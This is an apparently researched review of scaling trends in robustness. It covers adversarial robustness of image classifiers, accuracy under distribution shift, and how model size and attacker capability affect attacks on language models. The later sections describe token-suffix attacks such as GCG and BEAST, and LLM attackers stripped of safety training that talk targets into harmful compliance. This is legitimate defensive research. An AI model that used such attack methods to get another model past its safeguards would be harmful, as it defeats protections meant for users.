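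The forecast that robustness levels off near 90% assumes perfect generated images. With the best images available in the study, the same formula levels off at about 84%. Even with unlimited perfect data, matching human performance would take an estimated 10^30 FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The exact figure is unreliable because the curve is almost flat there. With these constants, going from 88% to 89% takes roughly a thousand times more compute, so a tiny change in E would change the estimate by orders of magnitude. The estimate is still a good reason to doubt that anyone will match human performance by scaling this recipe.

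The existence of the plateau is less certain than the slope. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their data in three ways, including a plain power law with no floor. At 10^25 FLOPs, with an FID of 1.76, the plain law predicts a loss of 0.50 (about 88% accuracy), while the two formulas with a floor predict 0.61 and 0.63 (about 80% and 79%). The largest run used a seven-thousandth of that compute, so no existing model can settle the question. The two formulas with a floor also give slightly different ceilings. With perfect images, the version with eight constants has an irreducible loss of 0.52, which puts the ceiling at 87%.

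Converting loss to accuracy requires a second extrapolation. The line is based on models with losses of roughly 0.7 and above, and nobody has checked that it stays straight down to 0.5. Any evidence for a ceiling must therefore come from outside the fit.

### Three people and GPT-4

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images themselves. Limits on pixel changes, such as 8/255, are supposed to keep the correct label unchanged. But if an attack makes a horse look like a dog to everyone, "horse" is no longer a fair answer, and even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong.

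They took the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack and showed the altered versions to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. Each chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the original versions. On average, they got about 64% of the altered images right. Assuming they would also get the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% of the altered images right, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

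An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of the wrong thing. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

This gives the floor in the formula a plausible cause. The 727 images are 7.3% of the test set, so a classifier that got every valid image right and never guessed luckily would score 92.7%. The human average of 90.46% is even closer to the formula's 90%. But the closeness is partly luck, since the formulas put the ceiling anywhere from 87% to 90%, and the human figure depends on several choices:

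- Three colleagues who knew the research are a very small sample, and a different rule for validity would give a different count.
- The people also missed some of the original, unaltered images. Their accuracy on the altered versions was about 25% lower, which implies that they got some 300 to 400 of the originals wrong. Those would account for three or four of the nine and a half points they lost.
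- The attack targeted the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their score a good deal further, and Bartoldson and colleagues warn that 90.46% is not a measure of human robustness.
- The invalid images came from attacks on one particular model. Earlier work found that people are fooled more easily by attacks on more robust networks, so a better classifier might produce a different number of invalid images.

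Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid images can explain why a score of 100% is unrealistic, but not why the network does so much worse than people on images that people can still recognize.

### The leaderboards in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers in July 2026. The records stood as follows.

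| Data and limit on the attacker | Models listed | Highest robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

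CIFAR-100 has images like CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes. The limit on ImageNet is half as large, so the ImageNet figure isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 figure.

The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so at least a year and a half had passed without a new record. Progress may have stopped, or researchers may have lost interest in submitting to an old benchmark. The 2024 formula would lead us to expect a stall from scaling alone, since each further point takes more compute than the last. But the stall is weak evidence for the formula, because nobody seems to have submitted a model from a much larger training run.

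The one later record on CIFAR-10 came from MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, rather than from scale. MeanSparse also holds the other three records in the table. Its CIFAR-10 entry has the same design as the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues and almost exactly the same ordinary accuracy, so it is probably that network with the modification added. It gained 1.57 points, which would take about four times the training compute according to the formula. The result therefore lies slightly above the 2024 curve, as expected when the recipe improves. A single model can't show whether the slope has changed, so this result doesn't test the exponents.

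The formula applies even less to the ImageNet record, because the model that holds it is a transformer, not a WideResNet. The constants would have to be refitted before the formula could be used there.

Bunzel was mainly interested in how much robustness lowers ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the listed models are on average 12.0 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the two gaps are 17.9 and 8.5 points. The matched gaps are approximate because, across all four lists, about half of the matched comparisons use a related design where nobody has published a figure for the same one. Anyone deciding whether to use a robust model needs to know the size of this drop in accuracy, but the formula can't give it because its loss combines ordinary and robust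 performance in one number.

### The formula against the four tests

The formula has nine constants, including the two that convert loss into accuracy. That is a lot for a law, though one can say in words what each one does. The broken power law seems worse by this standard, since it would need six constants to describe model size alone, and nobody has shown that robustness data require a curve with a bend.

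The formula predicts unseen cases well, but all of its successful predictions are close to the fitted data. Its most interesting prediction, the plateau, is for thousands of times more compute. At that scale, a formula fitted to the same runs without a floor predicts a very different result.

The evidence is thinnest on stability. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the accuracies by about a percentage point, which hardly affects the slope, but both attacks search for changes within the same limit. Nobody has refitted the constants under a substantially stronger attack. The formula also doesn't cover other kinds of attack. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifting hue and saturation without changing brightness cut the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

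Training methods matter too. Some researchers save compute by using a single-step attack on each training image, but these runs can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong single-step method that avoided this collapse in only half of its runs. With a safeguard added, all four runs avoided it and averaged 50.45% on AutoAttack with a small network. No smooth curve in size and data can predict whether a run without the safeguard will collapse. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with ten-step attacks, so their formula does not cover single-step methods.

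The formula passes the fourth test easily because it comes with a detailed statement of its range, which excludes networks that are far too small for their data. It stays in the middle of the three grades because its mechanism is only partly explained. Invalid images would produce a floor, but there is no derivation of the exponents 0.24 and 0.23.

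## Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on changed data

Models that do well on ordinary test images usually also do well on images from a different source, and the relation is often so tight that one score predicts the other to within a percentage point or two. This relation is simpler than the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, which covers one dataset and one family of networks, and it holds across many datasets and very different kinds of model. It is the best-known candidate for an empirical law of robustness, but it concerns distribution shift, not attacks. If it also held under attack, developers could estimate a model's robustness to attacks from an ordinary test score.

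Researchers suspected that years of work on the same test sets had produced models that did well only on those sets. To check, they built new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images. But when they plotted each model's accuracy on the new images against its accuracy on the original ones, the points lay close to a straight line.

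*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) shows how a mixture of easy and hard images can produce a line. Suppose every model's error rate is five times as high on hard images as on easy ones, and that hard images make up 10% of the old test set and 20% of the new one. A model with an error rate of 10% on easy images then has an error rate of 14% on the old set and 18% on the new one. For a model with an error rate of 5% on easy images, the rates are 7% and 9%. Every model's error rate grows by the same factor, so all the models lie on one line.

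### Straight lines on stretched axes

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. For 78 models with no special robustness training, they fitted lines relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on new sets of unmodified images. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set (r² = 1.00 after rounding). It was good for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes (0.95), and for frames from two video collections (0.95 and 0.83).

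*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the result with more than 3,000 trained models, including modern networks and old methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Changed data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
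| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures with the same ten labels | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

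On CIFAR-10, accuracy moved along the same line when Miller and colleagues changed the models' size, stopped training early or used as little as 1% of the training images.

Both groups rescaled the axes before fitting a line. On an ordinary scale, going from 70% to 71% looks the same as going from 98% to 99%, although the second step removes half of the remaining errors. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which applies the function Φ⁻¹ from randomized smoothing and turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. If a line on this scale has a slope of 0.7 and passes through zero, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy gets 76% on the changed data, and one with 97.7% gets 92%. Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which has a similar effect.

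A line has only two constants, compared with nine for the curve in the previous section, and the same line fits models with little in common. But each change in the data needs its own line, and nobody can calculate the slope from a description of the change, so developers have to test some models on the new data first.

### Height above the line

A model may do better on changed data only because it is more accurate overall. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the changed data minus the accuracy the line predicts.

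Taori and colleagues give the example of model A, which scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on changed ones, and model B, which scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts 68% on the changed data for a model with A's ordinary accuracy and 79% for one with B's, then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −3. B is still the better choice for the changed data because it is slightly more accurate there, so they also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the changed data when a developer adds a robustness method to a model.

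Of the 86 models in their collection that used such a method, few rose above the lines. Training on far more data helped most on new test sets, but the gains were small and unreliable. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 image classes was 2.1 points above the line, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were up to 1.5 points above it. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below it.

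### Why the models line up

Miller and colleagues derive a line from a simple model of the data. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, and the classifier is linear, with a list of weights θ. In the changed data, the distance between the classes is multiplied by α and the noise by γ, and the class centres also move a distance β in some direction Δ. The new accuracy is then

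```
Φ⁻¹(new accuracy)  =  (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)  +  (β/γσ) · cos(angle between Δ and θ)
```

The first term on the right is a line with slope α/γ. The second term differs from model to model, but it is tiny if Δ is random, because two unrelated directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.018.

The derivation requires the noise in the data to keep its shape, meaning the relative amount of variation in each direction. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equal, independent noise to every colour value violates this condition. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, doing so gave an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the added noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This test came from the theory, and few regularities in this field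 have passed a test of that kind.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the trends without any assumption about clouds. They argue that a better model correctly classifies nearly everything that a weaker one does. They compared every pair among 66 ImageNet models. The images that only the weaker model classified correctly always made up less than 9% of the test set, and less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

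If three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything the weaker ones do, then the middle model gets an extra 10% of the images right and the best model another 10%. If each of these two extra groups makes up 12% of a new test set, the steps between the models are still equal, so the three stay on a line. The middle model leaves the line only if one group grows by more than the other.

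Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, such groups changed by factors of roughly 0.7 to 1.4. Mania and Sra prove that with changes of this size, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. If the three models made their mistakes independently, it could be 16 points off.

The probit scale may not mean much, since two joined straight pieces on ordinary axes fit the 66 models almost as well as one probit line (R² of 0.997 against 0.998). Mania and Sra also can't explain why models make such similar mistakes. They mention one exception, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. It did better on ImageNetV2 than the line predicted, and they guess that it makes different mistakes from earlier models.

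### Predicting accuracy without labels

Fitting the accuracy line normally requires labels for some of the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way around this that uses how often two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. For neural networks, agreement on the new data also follows a line when plotted against agreement on the old data, and this line has nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line.

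Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84% of the old images and 76% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 92%. These are the same points as in the earlier example, so the slope is again 0.7. If a network has 93.3% accuracy on the old images, the probit of its accuracy is 1.5. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.05, which corresponds to about 85% accuracy on the new images.

An older and simpler method uses the rate of agreement as the estimate of accuracy. In theory this works only if the models are well calibrated, meaning that they are right about 80% of the time when they are 80% confident. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that the method can rank models well even when they are poorly calibrated. The correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.926 on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other renditions, and 0.979 on RxRx1, where calibration was much worse. A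 correct ranking is less useful than a correct estimate of accuracy, because even the top-ranked model could be too inaccurate to use.

### Where the line bends or reverses

Medical images provided an early counterexample. In the Camelyon17 dataset, the task is to detect tumours in small patches of tissue, and the changed data come from a hospital not represented in the training set. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital.

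Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a downward trend in the same data. They retrained the last layer of each of ten trained networks many times, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, more passes raised ordinary accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The trend was much clearer among another 24,000 classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another. They also found inverse relations in four of five other datasets, including one in which models sort scientific abstracts by subject and the changed data come from a different period.

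Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed such cases because they compared too narrow a range of models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. This is a good criticism of studies that keep only the models with the best ordinary accuracy. It applies less to Miller and colleagues, who varied the length of training, though mostly on other datasets.

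Errors in the training labels can also reverse the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels are enough when the data also contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. A model can use these features to fit the wrong labels, which may do little harm on familiar data but can cause large errors when the data change. They prove a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers.

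### Whether benchmarks and averages produce the line

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps on the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, a model may recognise water birds by the water behind them. If such shortcuts were common and the changed data reversed them, the models that relied on them most would do best on the original data and worst on the changed data. The straight lines therefore seemed to show that harmful shortcuts are rare.

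Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. They derive conditions under which a benchmark can reliably test whether models depend on shortcuts, and a benchmark that meets them should not show a strong upward line. Most popular benchmarks do show one, so in their view these benchmarks lack the changes that would expose shortcuts. If they are right, the line holds, but only for changes that leave the shortcuts working.

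Another possibility is that averaging hides the failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the changed data for large groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse. For each dataset, the table gives the largest group they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

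| Task | Examples in the changed data | Largest group with a reversed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding signs of disease in chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Detecting toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Detecting tumours, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Recognising objects in photos from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Identifying animals at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
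| Recognising objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over the selected 77%. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the better of two models scores 68% on the selected images and 90% on the rest, while the worse one scores 70% and 50%. Over all the images, the better model scores 73% and the worse one 65%. A correlation gives the direction of a relation, not its size, so a strongly negative one may reflect a loss of only a point or two.

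Anyone who searches enough groups will find some odd ones, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the groups using one set of models and measured the correlations on another. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two sets had entirely different designs. Random groups of the same size kept the upward line. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the chosen groups are not just collections of hard or mislabelled examples. It is still unclear what most of the chosen groups have in common. One version of the abstract calls the upward line "often" an artifact of averaging, while the version in the conference proceedings uses the safer "can be".

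### Scale and 36 vision models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* relates robustness to scale instead of ordinary accuracy. Researchers at ETH Zurich compared 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They averaged each model's attack success rate (ASR) over six kinds of test and fitted

```
ASR  =   55.53 −  3.16 · log10(training images)
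ASR  =  141.18 − 13.39 · log10(parameters)
```

Ten times more data is thus associated with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times more parameters with one 13.4 points lower. Larger models also tend to have more training data (the correlation is 0.59), so each formula attributes some of one variable's effect to the other. When both variables are fitted together, the benefit of ten times more data shrinks to 0.46 points, while that of ten times more parameters is still 12.5 points.

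The joint fit may understate the effect of data. Two of the models are CLIP networks of the same size from the same project. The one trained on 400 million images has a success rate of 27.1%, and the one trained on 2.5 billion has a rate of 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. But another CLIP network of that size, trained on 2 billion images from other sources, has a rate of 18.5%, so the choice of images and other details of training can matter more than the quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, has a rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images.

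The formula for model size can't hold far beyond the data. The largest model in the data has about 3 billion parameters, and the formula predicts a success rate of 14% at that size. The predicted rate falls to 1% at 30 billion parameters and to zero at 35 billion.

Despite the paper's title, its tests are mostly corruptions and changes of style:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
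- two families of geometric patterns laid over the image
- objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds
- standard corruptions such as noise, blur and fog
- artistic renditions of the objects

None of these involves a search for the change that would fool a particular model. The researchers leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so the formulas describe how often models fail on difficult images, not how well they resist an adaptive attacker. The researchers also don't follow Taori and colleagues' recommendation to compare models of equal ordinary accuracy. Larger models are usually more accurate, so accuracy on the line may explain part of the trend.

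### When someone chooses the inputs

Miller and colleagues derive the linear relation by assuming that the direction of change is independent of the models. They note that the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. With 3,072 dimensions, a previously negligible term can grow about 55 times larger for a model whose weights point directly against the change, while another model of equal accuracy is hardly affected.

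Suppose instead that an attacker picks a separate direction for each model. If the attacker can only move inputs a fixed total distance, every linear classifier in this theory drops by the same amount on the probit scale, so the line shifts down but remains a line. Under the usual limit on each colour value, however, the drop depends on how evenly a classifier spreads its weights over the values, and it can again vary by a factor of up to 55. Whether ordinary accuracy predicts robust accuracy therefore depends on the threat model, even for the simplest classifiers.

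Taori and colleagues studied real networks with robustness methods or extra training data. Among these, the correlation between resistance to PGD attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05, or almost zero. For resistance to noise, blur and similar corruptions, it was 0.24. Adversarial training did help with some other changes. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than the same network without adversarial training.

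They also tested a mild kind of worst case, in which a model must classify the hardest frame around a given moment in a video. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the line in one collection and 4.9 in the other. But adversarial training had lowered ordinary accuracy so much that models based on ResNet-50, a common design, were 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the same network trained without it.

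An adversary can break the linear trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on changed data just by choosing which unaltered images to test on. ImageNet-A contains only web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 do little better than chance on these photographs, while above that level each extra point of ordinary accuracy comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The trend bends at the accuracy of the model used to choose the photographs, so choosing them with a different model would probably move the bend. Salaudeen and colleagues also chose real examples according to how models behaved, and on their selection, models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse.

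Agreement between models does not predict accuracy on changed data any more reliably. An attack that pushes two networks toward the same wrong label raises their agreement while lowering their accuracy, so a developer relying on agreement would overestimate the networks' accuracy.

Ordinary accuracy is somewhat predictive of accuracy under attack among models that share a training method, such as the briefly trained networks of Cubuk and colleagues. The relation reverses across training methods, since adversarially trained models are less accurate on unaltered images but far more robust to attack. A line fitted to models' accuracy on ordinary and naturally changed data can help a hospital guess how well a model will do on images from a new scanner, but it can't be used to reliably estimate how much damage an attacker could do.

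## Whether larger and more capable language models are harder to attack

Companies keep making language models larger and more capable, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. If attack success fell along a known curve as models grew, developers would gain some robustness without extra security work and could predict how much. But attackers benefit from growth too, because they can also use the new models and the extra compute.

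### Size without a defence

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of size in two families of models. The Pythia models have between 7.6 million and 12 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models have up to 14 billion. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text by the same procedure, so they differ mainly in size.

To avoid having to define harm, Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers that choose between two answers. They used six tasks:

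- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful: which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful?
- Harmless: which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: which of these two words is longer?

In the main tests, the attacker may add ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a text. An attack succeeds if the model classified the text correctly before the change and wrongly after it. The simplest attack, RandomToken, tries tokens at random. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients and is much stronger.

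Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. In an earlier version of the paper, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), GCG succeeded on almost 100% of film reviews against the smallest model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no difference. The gain on film reviews also depends on the strength of the attack. Howe and colleagues stopped GCG after ten rounds on that task because with more rounds the success rates were all close to 100%.

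Chance also has a large effect on robustness. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a post about the project's early results, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) took several copies of each model from the last 3% of its pretraining and trained each copy on the same task. Among the larger models, these nearly identical copies varied a lot in robustness. Such chance differences, including the random seed, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Howe and colleagues suspect that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, only some of which are robust. They found no clean formula linking size to attack success.

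The study's only generative task used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Larger Qwen2.5 models did better on it after a GCG attack, but they also did better before the attack, so the difference is not all due to robustness.

### What extra compute buys the attacker

The pattern is much smoother when the attacker's compute varies and the model stays the same. On most tasks, Howe and colleagues found roughly straight lines when they plotted the success rate on a logit scale against the logarithm of attack compute. This is equivalent to a power law for the odds of success:

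```
success rate / (1 − success rate)  =  c · (attack compute)^a
```

Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a is 0.5, a hundred times more compute multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the success rate to 53%. If a is 0.25, the same increase multiplies the odds by 3.2 and raises the success rate to 26%. These exponents are invented, but they show why a smaller exponent is good for the defender.

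Larger models had smaller exponents in most of the tests. The table shows the effect of size for each combination of attack, model family and task. BEAST, a third attack, adds 25 tokens.

| Attack | Models | Larger models gave attackers a smaller return | Little effect of size | Larger models gave attackers a bigger return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Pythia | Spam, IMDB, Helpful, Harmless | PasswordMatch, WordLength | |
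| RandomToken | Pythia | Spam, IMDB, Helpful, Harmless, PasswordMatch | | WordLength |
| BEAST | Pythia | Harmless | | Spam |
| GCG | Qwen2.5 | Spam, Harmless | | |
| BEAST | Qwen2.5 | Harmless | | Spam |

Larger size helped the defender in 13 of the 18 combinations, though one of these (GCG against Qwen2.5 on Harmless) is doubtful because the fitted trend points the other way. The Spam results are the hardest to reconcile with a law because the effect of size reversed when the attack changed. In both families, GCG got a smaller return against larger models, while BEAST got a bigger one.

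### Fewer examples but more compute

Howe and colleagues also trained the models to resist attack. In each round, they attacked some of the training texts, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of texts from the pool and ordinary texts. Before this training, a strong GCG attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the Spam models. After five rounds of 1,000 examples each, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest.

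Adversarial training took much less compute than making the models bigger. In one case, it used less than 2% of the pretraining compute and cut the attack success rate from 95% to 2%.

Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models need fewer examples to become robust but more compute overall, because each example takes more compute in a larger model. If a model has ten times as many parameters and needs half as many examples, its training still takes about five times the compute. A developer who relies on human testers to find attacks may still prefer a large model, because examples are then scarcer than compute.

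### The offence-defence slope

Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker must spend when a defender spends more. They fixed a low success rate, such as 5%, and measured the attack compute needed to reach it after different amounts of adversarial training. With both axes logarithmic, the slope s of the resulting line is the exponent in

```
attack compute needed  =  constant · (adversarial training compute)^s
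```

A slope of 1 is parity, where a defender who doubles their compute forces the attacker to double theirs. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the defender's compute forces the attacker to increase theirs by a factor of only 1.41, and the defender must quadruple their compute to make the attacker double theirs. With a slope above 1, the attacker must increase compute by a larger factor than the defender does, so scaling up favors the defender.

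The paper plots the measured slopes but doesn't list their values. In the 2025 version, all of them are below 1, so attackers can keep up by increasing their compute by a smaller factor than defenders do. Earlier accounts were more favorable to defenders. Gleave (2024), a co-author, said in a talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, that doubling adversarial training doubles the compute attackers need. The 2024 version of the paper found rough parity only for smaller models on Spam, and an advantage for attackers on IMDB.

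How the slope changes with model size is less clear. In the 2024 version, size hardly affected the slope on IMDB and possibly lowered it on Spam, which would favour attackers. The 2025 version suggests instead that larger adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run. That would require the slope to rise above 1 in models larger than any in the study. This is an extrapolation from a trend whose direction changed between versions, so I would not rely on it much.

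The slope also doesn't show how much compute an attack takes to begin with. Gleave notes that defence takes orders of magnitude more compute than attack. The two totals are not quite comparable, since a developer trains the model once and an attacker uses compute for each input, but the difference is large. Howe and colleagues point out that a hundredfold increase in the cost of an attack means little if the attack originally cost one cent, but a great deal if it cost $10,000. With a slope of 0.5, raising the cost from one cent to one dollar would take 10,000 times as much adversarial training.

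### Defences against unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training is of limited use if it only protects against the attack used in training. Models of every size that had trained against GCG with up to 64 rounds also resisted GCG with 128 rounds. Small models had more trouble when the attacker's tokens appeared nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end. Against this attack, larger Pythia models kept improving as training went on, while some of the smallest stopped improving and the smallest IMDB model got worse. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, coped with the change on Spam but not on Harmless, a much harder task.

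Training against RandomToken gave little protection against GCG. Across two tasks, only one model kept GCG's success rate below 50%. Small models gained more than large ones, whereas the early post reported that only the larger models gained. Howe and colleagues can't tell whether the protection was poor because RandomToken is a different kind of attack or because it is much weaker.

The evidence that large models generalise better comes mainly from tests that move the same kind of attack to another place in the text. It would be more convincing if the models had also resisted attacks that reword the text or argue with them.

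### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied attacks of that kind, in which one language model tries to talk another into complying with a harmful request. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets in all. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because most models would otherwise have refused to take part.

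They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. For each pair of attacker and target, they ran up to four kinds of attack on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and kept the result of the most successful attack. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. More capable targets were harder to attack, and a curve based on the target's score explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target.

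That figure leaves out four early Llama models, which were far more robust than their scores would predict. Three belong to the Llama 2 generation, known for refusing even harmless requests, and the fourth, Llama3-8b, seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Safety training can therefore matter more than capability. This makes the trend harder to interpret, because more capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training. Panfilov and colleagues could not separate the two effects because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for safety training.

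They also fitted a line to each target's results. If a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and t the target's, both as fractions, the median line is

```
gap                     =  ln( a/(1 − a) )  −  ln( t/(1 − t) )
ln( ASR/(1 − ASR) )     =  1.73 · gap  −  0.79
```

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62. For this attacker and a target that scores 0.80, the two logarithms are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The right-hand side of the second line is then −2.34, which gives a success rate of about 9%.

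| Attacker's score | Target at 0.62 | Target at 0.80 | Target at 0.90 | Target at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 31% | 9% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.898 | 89% | 64% | 30% | 11% |

Reading down a column shows what happens to a model that stays in use while attackers improve. A target at 0.80 is fairly safe at first, but attacks on it eventually succeed most of the time. If attackers and targets improve together, the gap stays at zero and the predicted success rate stays at 31%.

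In the formula's best test, a curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for leading closed models from Google and OpenAI, all of which were more capable than every attacker.

The far end of the curve is less certain. With 50 requests, the smallest success rate above zero is 2%, which is too few requests to distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. At a gap of −3.5, the median line gives 0.1%, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that measured rates beyond this gap stayed at or below 20%. Gaps that large also involve very weak attackers. If the target scores 0.85, the attacker would score about 0.15, not far above random guessing.

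The constants also change with the attack. Stronger attacks shifted the curve and made it steeper, and Llama 3 targets had a different curve. Panfilov and colleagues called their results "laws" in the original title and "trends" in the revised version. "Trends" seems right, since a new method of attack would require a new fit.

### A forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues use the last row of the table to forecast how well human testers will do against stronger models. They treat a human tester as an attacker with a fixed score of 0.898. As models pass that score, the tester's predicted success rate falls, from 64% against a target at 0.80 to 11% against one at 0.95. They conclude that testing by hand will become much less effective and that developers will need automated attackers.

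The forecast depends heavily on the score assumed for the human attacker. Against a target scoring 0.95, a human scoring 0.80 would succeed 3% of the time, and one scoring 0.95 would succeed 31% of the time. Small errors in the benchmark also matter more as models approach a perfect score, because on the logit scale, going from 0.95 to 0.96 changes the gap more than five times as much as going from 0.62 to 0.63.

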